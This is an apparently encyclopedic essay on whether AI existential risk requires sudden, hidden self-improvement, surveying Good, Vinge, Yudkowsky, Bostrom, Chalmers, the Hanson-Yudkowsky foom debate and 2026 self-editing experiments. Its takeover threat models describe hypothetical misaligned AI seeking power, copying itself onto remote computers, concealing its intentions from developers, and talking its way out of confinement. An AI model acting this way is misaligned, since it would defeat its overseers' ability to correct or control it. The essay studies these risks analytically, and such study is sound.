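# Does the case for AI risk depend on sudden, hidden self-improvement, or only on progress faster than people can respond?

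## What do "sudden", "covert" and "fast" mean in arguments about AI risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. One of the oldest ideas behind this worry is that AI might come to improve itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion".

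Early arguments for catastrophe often described one program rewriting itself into something far beyond human ability within hours or days, before anyone outside noticed. AI systems in 2026 improve through training runs, experiments and research that take weeks or months and that at least their developers can observe. Whether this difference weakens the case for concern depends on whether the argument needed improvement to be sudden or hidden, or only faster than people can respond to.

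### The argument in five steps

In its general form the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers build very capable AI: systems that outperform people at tasks which bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
2. The goals of those systems differ from the goals people meant to give them. Researchers call such systems misaligned.
3. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the systems stand to gain from acquiring it.
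4. They are able to take it.
5. People fail to correct the error in time.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a longer version of the argument with six premises, each conditional on the ones before. He put the chance that all six will hold by 2070 at about 5 percent and a year later raised it to more than 10 percent, while describing his estimate as highly unstable. Critics dispute individual premises. For example, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to the mathematical theorems that others have used to support the third premise.

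This section is about the fifth step and assumes the other four. That step requires a failure of what Carlsmith calls "correction", in which people notice that a system is seeking power in ways nobody intended and prevent it from getting that power. Correction would be easy if a laboratory caught an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, because the laboratory could shut the system down. It would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Carlsmith thinks that efforts at correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he does not take this for granted.

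Whether people can respond in time depends on two periods. *Warning time* is the time between the first usable sign of danger and the point after which correction is no longer possible. *Response time* is the time people need to notice a sign, decide what to do and carry it out. The *critical try* is the first deployment or training of a system that could take control if it were misaligned. Developers can learn from any earlier failure, but nobody can correct a failure of the critical try itself.

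### Five properties of a takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Authors call a takeoff "hard" or "fast" if they expect it to be short and "soft" or "slow" if they expect it to be long, but they disagree about where to draw the line and what to measure. *Foom* is slang for a takeoff that is both very fast and local, meaning that one project or system gets far ahead of the rest of the world.

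In practice, people use "foom" and "hard takeoff" to mean more than fast progress. Carlsmith lists five kinds of takeoff that the literature tends to mix (fast, discontinuous, concentrated in one actor, explosive through AI-driven feedback, and driven by one system improving itself) and calls them "importantly distinct". The division below mostly follows his, but it combines the two AI-driven kinds and adds visibility, which his list leaves out.

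The simplest way to describe a takeoff's speed is by how long it lasts. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a scale on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares this scale with that of the researcher Paul Christiano, who defines slow takeoff by the growth of economic output. The two scales do not match, and even a slow takeoff on Christiano's is extremely rapid by historical standards. The word "slow" has misled people as a result, so it is safer to give the length in days, months or years. One contributor to *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls meeting many people who dismissed "foom", a very fast takeoff, as science fiction and recommended Christiano's view as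 though it were the calm alternative.

A *discontinuity* is a jump in ability well above what the earlier trend predicted. Progress can be fast without one. If some measure of AI ability has doubled every four months for several years, another doubling in four months is fast but on trend. A discontinuity can also take years to unfold, as when a field that has progressed slowly for decades makes twenty years' worth of progress in two.

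*Locality* is the degree to which the gains stay within one project. High locality leaves one company, state or AI system with abilities that nobody else can match, while low locality means competitors stay roughly level, however quickly they all advance. Neither settles whether people remain in control. Carlsmith points out that many misaligned systems of similar ability could together leave humans without power.

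A takeoff may be visible to the developer but not to governments, or to governments but not to the public. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI companies use their most relevant systems internally first, so machines could take over much of AI research and development without outsiders being able to see it. Outsiders might not see signs of it in the wider world either. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) says that the speed of a takeoff refers to how fast AI systems themselves change, and that people may wrongly expect massive disruption around them to accompany it. Companies already keep results secret from rivals, but an AI system that hid its activity from its own developer would be a different and more alarming case. This is usually what "covert" suggests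 in the older picture.

The last property is whether AI itself does the improving. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. Carlsmith uses the phrase only for a particular system that works on itself. Ord uses it much more broadly, to cover an AI that edits its own files, one that builds an entirely new successor, and any division of labour from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. The broader sense is more useful here because it covers what already happens. Models now generate training data for their successors, evaluate intermediate versions and steer training runs, according to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

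An *intelligence explosion* is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. None of the above amounts to one. A loop of self-improvement may speed up progress only somewhat, or it may fizzle out. How it behaves depends partly on its *generation time*, which is how long it takes for an AI to help produce an improved AI and for the improved AI to be put to work.

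### Source code and trained weights

The old picture of the loop had a very short generation time because of what its authors expected AI to be made of. A *seed AI*, in the early design idea, was a program that could understand and rewrite its own source code, and so grow from modest beginnings. (The name has since stretched: *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to any future AI that enhances its own architecture, algorithms and gathering of data.)

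Source code is text that a programmer can read, change and run again within seconds, and a program able to do the same to itself would need no one's help and hardly any time. The neural networks behind today's AI hold their abilities in numbers called weights, billions of them in a large model, which are set by training rather than written by programmers. A procedure called gradient descent runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs miss the target, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the miss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The source code in such a project mostly specifies how to train the model, so improving that code yields a better model only after someone has run the training. Changes to the software around a model, such as the tools it can call, take effect at once. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and developers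 avoid part of the delay by training an existing model further. Reading the weights directly is hard for machines as well as people. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could reliably read networks of 353 weights without tools but did worse at 3,457.

Experiments from November 2026 make this contrast less clear. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, to its graded answers on practice mathematics problems and to a limited number of runs of itself. They blocked every tool for training. In its best session, which took a few hours on a single graphics processor, the model wrote an edit that raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. It withdrew its edit in five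 of the first eight sessions. Each session also started from the original weights, so this was not yet a loop in which each edit builds on the last.

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had each edited model write the next edit. On the problems used to decide which edits to keep, the successive gains were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 percentage points. On separate test problems, the whole chain gained 1.45 points. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a much smaller model that edits itself in a similar way. The best runs more than quadrupled its original score on a mathematics test, but typical runs made little further progress when they continued. So an AI can now rewrite itself in a fairly literal sense, and one round of editing can take hours. However, Zhang and Li's series of gains does not look like the start of an explosion. Nothing about the process was covert either, since the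 researchers set up the sessions and used a fixed test outside the model's control to decide which edits to keep.

### Two invented cases

Suppose AI systems do most of a company's AI research. Over two years they go from matching an ordinary scientist to surpassing every human research group, along a curve the company's engineers had predicted. The company sells only older models and publishes nothing. Its staff follow the whole process, but the government learns of it only near the end, and the public later still. This takeoff is long, continuous, highly local, driven by AI, and hidden from everyone but the developer.

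Now suppose that a few university researchers, working without AI assistance, discover a far better way to train neural networks and post it online. A dozen companies in several countries adopt it at once. Within two months their systems make the same advance, from the level of an ordinary scientist to far beyond that of any human group. Nobody could have predicted the jump from earlier trends, and newspapers report the systems' test scores daily. This takeoff is short, discontinuous, spread across many projects and entirely public, and it involves no AI self-improvement.

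The cases differ on all five properties. Neither is foom, since the first is local but not very fast and the second is fast but not local, but it would be odd to call either safe for that reason. In the first, officials might not get a usable sign until the twenty-third month of a two-year takeoff, which would leave them a short warning time. In the second, everybody gets the sign in the first week but has less than two months to act on it.

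### Two readings of the fifth step

On one reading, the danger requires an AI to rewrite itself secretly overnight. People fail to correct the error because they never learn of it, or learn of it a few hours too late to act. If this is right, the argument depends on how AI improves, and evidence that each improvement takes weeks of training in full view of the developer would weaken it considerably.

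On the other reading, the danger requires only that warning time be shorter than response time, however long each is. Sudden or hidden progress could cause this by shortening the warning time, but so could slow institutions, by lengthening the response time. Evidence about how long training takes still matters, but it cannot settle the question without evidence about how long companies and governments take to act.

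Recent authors lean towards the second reading. Carlsmith holds that any of his five kinds of takeoff can make an important difference but that serious risks can arise without them, though he has met people who assume that the risk needs some combination of them. Ord worries that self-improving AI would speed up capabilities relative to "society's ability to understand and respond", and Chan and colleagues expect progress in an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking. These are statements of position, and someone who holds the first reading could reply that people usually catch errors that unfold over months where their makers can see them.

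AI could also be dangerous without advancing quickly, a possibility that fits neither reading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a path to permanent disempowerment in which people delegate more and more decisions to AI, institutions come to depend on it, and realistic ways of taking the authority back gradually disappear. This path need not begin with an acute disaster. If something like that could happen over decades, with ample warning throughout, then the danger doesn't require even the speed that the second reading assumes.

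## How fast, and how hidden, was self-improvement in the early writing?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the oldest of these texts, Good (1965) thought it more likely than not that a machine far more intelligent than any human would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He did not estimate how long the intelligence explosion would then take.

Good's other remarks suggest a fairly slow and conspicuous process. He expected a very large artificial neural network, which people would teach much as they teach a child, by reward and punishment. He wrote that simulating all of a person's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that backers would provide more than about £100 million. Large grants might come once people and computers working closely together had done something impressive, perhaps by 1980. He also mentioned a science fiction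 story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Only one of Good's guesses suggests a sudden jump. He thought that if a machine of ordinary human intellect were possible, doubling the cost would probably be enough for ultraintelligence. That implies a small difference in cost, but it doesn't tell us how long the step would take. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and it mentions only in passing the chance that humans will become redundant, so he wasn't arguing that the machine would lead to catastrophe.

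### Vinge's runaway

Short timescales first appear in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean the point at which minds greater than human take over from people in driving progress. He compared it with the rise of humankind. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it, while people can test an idea in their heads, thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such tests much faster than people do would be a similar advance, and it could build still more intelligent machines in still less time.

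Vinge thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye". Elsewhere in the paper he uses a plainly loose range, asking what the world will be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such mind appears, and answers that the human era will be over. His reason for expecting something abrupt was that writing the software would probably take many false starts, so computers might already be much more powerful than a brain by the time anyone succeeded.

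Vinge expected outsiders to see many signs before the runaway, as machines took over higher and higher levels of work and new ideas spread faster and faster. He thought the event that set it off would probably still come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting parameters in a model that had never done anything remarkable.

Vinge's case for loss of control doesn't depend on that surprise. He argued that a ban would fail even if every government understood and feared the threat, because automation is such an advantage in business and war that a ban would only give that advantage to someone else. He also argued that physical confinement would fail. If you were locked in a house by people who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could spend five years working out advice that would get them to let you out, and less than three minutes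 would pass for them. Both arguments work just as well if the machine took twenty years to build and newspapers covered every stage. By 2005 Vinge was treating the length of the transition as an open question. The notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* include a "soft takeoff" that lasts years, with a beginning and end that people might dispute.

### The halving series

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was the first of these authors to attach a calculation to the idea. He announced an essay on the subject to a mailing list in November 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1996). People usually repeat the essay's lines about the speed of computers, as the blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity* does.

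Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because engineers need about two years of work to double it. Now let AI researchers with human ability do the engineering, and let them run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes them 24 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes 12 months by the calendar, the one after that takes 6, and so on. The total approaches a limit:

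24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 / (1 − ½) = 48 months.

After ten doublings, the researchers think about a thousand times faster than at the start, and less than a day and a half remains before computer power becomes infinite. After twenty, they think a million times faster, and two minutes remain. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky therefore has computer power reaching infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. Another post of the period, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, uses doublings of eighteen months, which shortens the four years to three.

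Most of those 48 months would look quite ordinary. The first doubling after human-level AI takes as long as doublings did before, and after 45 months the researchers are only sixteen times faster. Nearly all of the acceleration comes in the last few weeks. On a literal reading of the calculation, anyone who recognised the arrival of human-level AI would have nearly four years to act.

The series continues only while faster thinking is all the researchers need. They must never have to wait for a factory or for an experiment that runs at its own pace, and they must move onto each new computer as soon as they have designed it. The laws of physics must always permit another doubling, and the work must not grow too quickly. The economist Robin Hanson immediately questioned the last condition. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in his post, Hanson pointed out that getting smarter might become harder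 so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that speed alone would outpace any increase in difficulty.

That reply is wrong as it stands. Suppose each doubling takes *g* times as much work as the one before. The researchers also double their speed each time, so each interval is *g*/2 times the previous one, and for *g* below 2 the intervals add up to 24 / (1 − *g*/2) months. If the work never grows, *g* is 1 and the limit is the original 48 months. If the work grows by half each time, the limit is 96 months. If it doubles each time, every doubling takes 24 months, and if it more than doubles, progress slows down. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, added that computer power is not the same as smartness.

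If waiting for factories means that no doubling can take less than three months, the intervals run 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on, and speed no longer becomes infinite at any date. But from the forty-second month onwards, the researchers still become sixteen times faster every year, which is fast by a legislature's standards.

Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the series as a prediction. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) described it as an illustration of positive feedback and conceded that nothing justified continuing it forever. His main complaint, however, was that the series was pessimistic because it included gains in speed but not in intelligence. Ten years later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined giving engineers at the chip maker Intel much older or much newer computers. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would shift from eighteen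 months to nineteen or seventeen, because computing power wasn't what held the engineers back. The halving series avoids this problem only because its engineers are themselves programs, so a faster chip speeds up their thinking as well as their tools.

### Why a seed AI would be quick

By about 2000, Yudkowsky's main picture of self-improvement was the seed AI, a program that rewrites its own source code. LessWrong's *Seed AI* page credits him with the term. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he described a seed AI that enhances itself until it can decide what to do next.

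Early writers expected self-improvement to be fast partly because a seed AI would have access to its own code. People can learn, practise and pass on better methods, but nobody has rewritten the brain that does the learning. A seed AI could improve the routine it uses to solve problems and restore the old version whenever a change failed. It could also work at the speed of a processor, without sleep. If a change worked, every copy could have it in the time it takes to send a file, whereas raising and training another human expert takes decades. More computers would also help immediately, because the program could spread onto them.

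How much feedback speeds up self-improvement depends on how much work each new improvement takes. In an invented example, a program needs one hour to find a rewrite that makes it 10 percent faster, and further rewrites of the same size are always available. If each rewrite takes the same amount of work, the program finds each one a little sooner than the last, and the total time never exceeds 11 hours, however many rewrites it makes. If each takes 10 percent more work than the last, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, and the program finds a new rewrite every hour. If each takes 20 percent more work, the intervals between rewrites keep getting longer.

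Even in the last case, the program becomes much faster before this matters. It needs 49 rewrites to become about a hundred times faster. They take 11 hours if the difficulty stays constant, two days if it rises by 10 percent with each rewrite, and 32 days if it rises by 20 percent. So self-improvement can be fast even under an assumption that rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense. But the program would not get this far if it ran out of rewrites first, and no one writing around 2000 had evidence about how many a real program would find.

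Yudkowsky (2001) gave his clearest forecast in *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, a reply to someone who had used the halving series to calculate that progress would become infinite in March 2004. He wrote that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection" and would in any case begin only once AIs could do research as well as humans. After that, he expected "a couple of weeks, not a couple of years", because he thought better software and more hardware would easily take a human-level AI to superintelligence.

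The same post shows why outsiders might see nothing. Yudkowsky's correspondent had picked up a figure of 32 processors for developing a seed AI and worked out that about $10,000 would soon buy twice as much. Yudkowsky replied that he had made up the figure as an example, and that it was for a program still in development, not one of human ability. But he did think any profitable business could already afford enough hardware to start, if it knew what it was doing. Such a project would be obscure without anyone having to hide it, because, unlike Good's machine, it would have no giant budget or building to attract attention.

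Elsewhere Yudkowsky was less sure that the process would run smoothly. In *Singularity Analysis*, a seed AI's progress depends on its intelligence, efficiency and computing power. Computing power is limited in the short term, even if the limit is the whole internet, and progress can stall, quite possibly at the human level. A mailing-list post apparently also by him, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, predicts "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Either each gain is enough to produce the next or it isn't, so progress should be very easy or very hard and seldom in between. Its author allows that a seed AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap as it happens. A stall at each bottleneck would give the programmers something to examine, which they wouldn't have if the program became superintelligent overnight.

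Whether each gain in ability helps produce the next is an empirical question, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy has used chess to cast doubt on it. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially over more than thirty years, but the playing strength of the best programs rose only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, a machine that is much better at design might still improve its successor only modestly. However, the comparison depends on the scale used. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and every extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a linear rise in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has established whether the ability to do AI research is more like Elo points or the odds of winning.

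### Chalmers and the returns on thinking

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to state the argument without assuming that self-improvement would be sudden or hidden. In his version, AI of human ability leads to AI beyond human ability, and that leads to AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He allowed centuries for the whole sequence and decades for each of the later steps, provided that no disaster or deliberate decision gets in the way. As in Good's argument, each generation of machines designs the next. Hanson, in *When Is "Soon"?*, noted that Chalmers seemed to be inspired by Yudkowsky's much quicker scenarios while claiming only that it would happen "within centuries". Chalmers's argument therefore doesn't depend on suddenness, but it also establishes less, because it leaves open whether people would have time to respond.

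Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. His summary, *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve its hardware and algorithms. He defended a hard takeoff in the paper, but his statement of the thesis gives no number of days or weeks. These returns made the difference between 11 hours and 32 days in the example above, and modern growth models are also meant to measure them.

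### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom put the same considerations into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it is high when a lot of skilled effort yields a small gain.

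While a steady team of humans does the work and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises at a constant rate. At the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to supply most of the effort itself. Optimization power then rises with intelligence, so growth becomes exponential if recalcitrance still stays the same. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and the growth rate is constant again. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential, and in simple cases intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. The halving series is an example, because a fixed amount of work per doubling means that each additional unit of speed takes less work than the one before.

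Bostrom gave reasons for expecting recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, to be low at the critical stage. The system might need only one more insight to work. Large amounts of computing power might already be available to the new software. A system that had just learned to understand what it read could also absorb much of what people have written within a short time. Meanwhile, optimization power, the effort put into improving the system, would be rising, since early success would attract money and staff even before the system drove most of its own improvement. He concluded that a slow takeoff was less likely than a moderate or fast one. According to Brundage's (2015) review of the book, Bostrom said only that superintelligence would follow human-level AI "perhaps fairly soon thereafter".

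Bostrom's formula does not by itself predict how fast progress will be, because optimization power and recalcitrance have no agreed units and any rate fits some pair of values. His forecast comes from his judgement that optimization power will be high while recalcitrance is low. The main question is still Hanson's earlier one about how quickly the task gets harder.

Bostrom's three takeoff lengths differ in how much time they leave people to deliberate and respond. If a takeoff lasts decades, people can train experts, test several approaches and build new institutions as it happens. If it lasts months or a few years, they have some chance to respond but little time to analyse the situation or settle complicated disputes between countries, so they must rely on existing institutions. If it lasts minutes, hours or days, they can hardly deliberate at all, and the outcome depends on earlier preparations.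 It may be too late before anyone notices anything unusual. Bostrom thought a takeoff of a year or two would leave people a few more options, but he did not think it would be safe.

### Premise or forecast?

The texts differ at least as much about time as about how improvement would happen.

| Text | How improvement happens | Stated length | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Machines design better machines or acquire new equipment | None | A very expensive project |
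| Vinge, 1993 | Minds beyond the human level create still greater ones | From a "blink" to a month or two | Growing automation, then a surprise |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | AI researchers speed up the computers they run on | 48 months from human level | Several doublings, the first at the usual pace |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | A seed AI rewrites its software and takes on more hardware | About two weeks from human level | Perhaps nothing, since a small project could start it |
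| Chalmers, 2010 | Each generation designs the next | Decades per step, centuries in all | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Ability goes back into hardware and algorithms | None in the statement of the thesis | Not specified |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Optimization power exceeds recalcitrance by a wide margin | Minutes to days, or months to years, less probably longer | In a fast takeoff, possibly nothing |

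Vinge, Bostrom and, in 2001, Yudkowsky all forecast a rapid takeoff and gave arguments for expecting one. They didn't need the forecast to claim that machines would end up far more capable than people, since Good and Chalmers made that claim without it. They needed it for the practical conclusion that people have to work out how to control such a system before the takeoff begins, because they will learn nothing useful once it is under way. A two-week takeoff would support that conclusion very strongly, but a two-year takeoff would also support it if the necessary research takes five years, so the conclusion doesn't require a takeoff as rapid as the one they forecast.

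Some of the emphasis on speed also came from engineering caution. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) has a section on which assumptions count as "conservative" for someone designing a safe AI. Assuming slow progress is cautious in a forecast, but a cautious designer has to prepare for fast progress, just as an engineer builds a bridge for more traffic than anyone expects. Someone can sensibly design for a takeoff of a few hours while believing it will probably take much longer, so readers who saw only the design assumption could easily have mistaken it for a prediction.

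None of these writers made secrecy essential. Good expected his machine to need grants, and Vinge thought that universal knowledge of the danger would not stop anyone. The early Yudkowsky thought a seed AI might go unnoticed because it was small, which is a matter of luck and cost. Bostrom came closest, because he described an AI that conceals its intentions while it prepares to act, but his ratio applies whether or not anyone is watching. Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky, described the scenarios Yudkowsky favoured as ones in which an apparently harmless machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. He added that Yudkowsky had never defined them precisely.

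## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about?

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. They debated it in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, some of the comments and a transcript of the live debate.

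By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that few developments in history could match its impact and risk, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about how likely a single AI, written by programmers rather than copied from a human brain, was to go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

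That description conflates the speed of the change, the lack of warning and the dominance of one system. Yudkowsky partly separated them when he wrote that most people who rejected his scenario objected to its speed, whereas Hanson objected to its being local.

### Yudkowsky's case for an explosion

Yudkowsky contrasted a seed AI, which would rewrite itself, with people, who can improve their methods but not the brains they learn with. He extended the contrast to evolution, since natural selection produced cats but cats have hardly changed how natural selection works. Human brains and natural selection both stay roughly fixed while their products accumulate.

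Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which turns linear growth, *mt*, into exponential growth, e^(*mt*). Human knowledge had already grown roughly exponentially while brains stayed the same, so he expected a steeper curve once the brains improved too. He thought the process should either peter out quickly or explode.

A reader objected that the equation for reinvestment allows any growth rate, however low, and so has no threshold between petering out and exploding. Yudkowsky's other comparison, a nuclear chain reaction, does have such a threshold. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if each leads to more than one. Yudkowsky pointed out that an average of only 1.0006 can double a reactor's output in a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to react.

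But that speed comes mostly from how short each neutron generation is. At a factor of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, which fit into a tenth of a second because each lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second. If each generation were a three-month training run, doubling at the same factor would take almost 290 years. An AI might gain far more per generation, and a program that edits its own code might need only minutes for each one. So growth continues if the factor is above the threshold, but its pace depends on both the gain per generation and how long each generation takes.

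Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting abrupt progress was *hardware overhang*, existing computing power that better software could use at once. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many legally. He allowed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI improve only ten times as fast, which would cut the fifty years to five and still not be a hard takeoff. However, every later improvement would also run on the extra machines, and he thought this could carry the AI over the threshold.

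He also expected jumps from insight, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He expected the largest jump, and "the real FOOM", when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject as well as its own code. One commenter found this reassuring, because if people add skills to an AI one at a time until it can rewrite a textbook, they might have years or decades of warning before the explosion starts, even if the explosion itself is short.

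Yudkowsky's historical evidence was the difference between chimpanzees and people. They share about 95 percent of their DNA and most of their brain anatomy, but only people build cities. In another post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guessed that modelling other minds helped our ancestors model their own, which supported language, which led to politics and competition to outwit each other. If a few alterations made so much difference in apes, a few might do the same in a computer program. He called this only a light suggestion, since the two lines had been separate for about five million years, long enough for many complicated changes. In 2011 he admitted that he was reasoning from a single case.

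### Would a takeoff of months or years count as foom?

In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson summarised the argument as he understood it and wrote that a computer could go "in a few days" from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. In his reply, Yudkowsky neither accepted nor corrected Hanson's figure, and said only that the curve would be flat below some threshold and "FOOM" above it. He gave his own figure later, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, where he used "fast" to mean "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", which rules out years but doesn't mention months.

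*Hard Takeoff* doesn't estimate how long a takeoff would last, because Yudkowsky didn't believe anyone could calculate that. A commenter objected that he then couldn't say foom might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that an asteroid's path can be hard to predict even when it's easy to see that it will probably miss a small target. He argued that people could comfortably follow events at only a narrow range of the possible speeds, so an AI would probably be either too slow to matter or too fast to follow.

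This answer works only if the AI's speed doesn't depend on ours. Another commenter pointed out that it does, because people do all the work on an AI at the start, perhaps for many years, and the AI still depends on the human economy for parts after that. A different commenter thought six months was already an unlikely upper limit but doubted that people could react even then, since the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to take control.

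*Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, in which Yudkowsky lists the paths his analysis allows, comes closest to settling the question. He allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability without much help from the AI itself, though he thought this unlikely and said it would count somewhat against him. He did not think such an AI could continue smoothly past the cleverest humans without exploding. Foom could therefore follow a climb of many years, but a takeoff that itself lasted years would not have been foom and would have been evidence that he was wrong. He never said whether a takeoff of months would count, but in 2017 Hanson described foom as taking hours to months.

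### Hanson's case for small gains

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools can be used to improve one another. The company plans to keep the best versions to itself, let them improve each other very quickly, and emerge only when it can dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

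The nearest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to improve the tools of the people who improve computers, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Engelbart was right about a great deal and had a capable team working on the plan for years, but the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at building tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

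Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because the tools Engelbart's team built, such as the computer mouse, did little to improve the team's own abilities. Hanson, however, doubted that minds have a few master components whose improvement would transform the whole. In a 2010 post he made fun of the idea by imagining theorists who discover the deep mathematics of cities and use it to design one so efficient that it takes over the world. Nobody expects this, he wrote, because a city works well when people get many details right, and he thought minds were similar.

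By the time of their live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a mind's power comes mainly from its architecture or its content. Hanson argued that a brain is powerful mainly because of what it contains, and that a machine in a basement would be hopelessly far behind unless it could inherit what people already know. He compared it to a city in an empty desert, which wouldn't draw many people away from New York just by having a better street plan. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have lived in the world as long as we have and contribute nothing to science, which suggests that architecture matters enormously. Hanson granted that something special had happened to our ancestors, but he thought most of our present advantage came from the culture built up since, so a small group of people with somewhat better brains, alone in a forest, would still lose to the rest of us.

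Much therefore depends on how many improvements as large as language remain to be found. Hanson thought a basement AI would need many of them, all easy to find, while Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough.

### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson compared the AI revolution to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and used the comparison to predict growth faster than any in history. But people tend to remember him as the one who expected slow change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about Yudkowsky's later exchange with Christiano, describes the AI revolution Hanson expected as "a gradual affair", like the earlier two.

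Hanson had set out the prediction earlier in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. By his estimates, the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and world output in the industrial era has doubled about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times faster with the move to farming and 60 times faster with the move to industry, and each transition took less time than a single doubling had taken before it. If a third transition followed the same pattern, Hanson wrote, the economy would soon double every week to month.

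His range is a little too fast for his own figures, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. The pattern is also a weak guide because it rests on two well-documented transitions that nobody fully understands and one or two earlier ones that are much more speculative. Hanson himself estimated a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as it had.

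Hanson expected the cause to be whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate each part of each neuron, producing a program that thinks like the person scanned. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. Manufacturers could then produce workers much faster than families can raise them. The cost of these workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and heavier use of computers would make computers improve faster.

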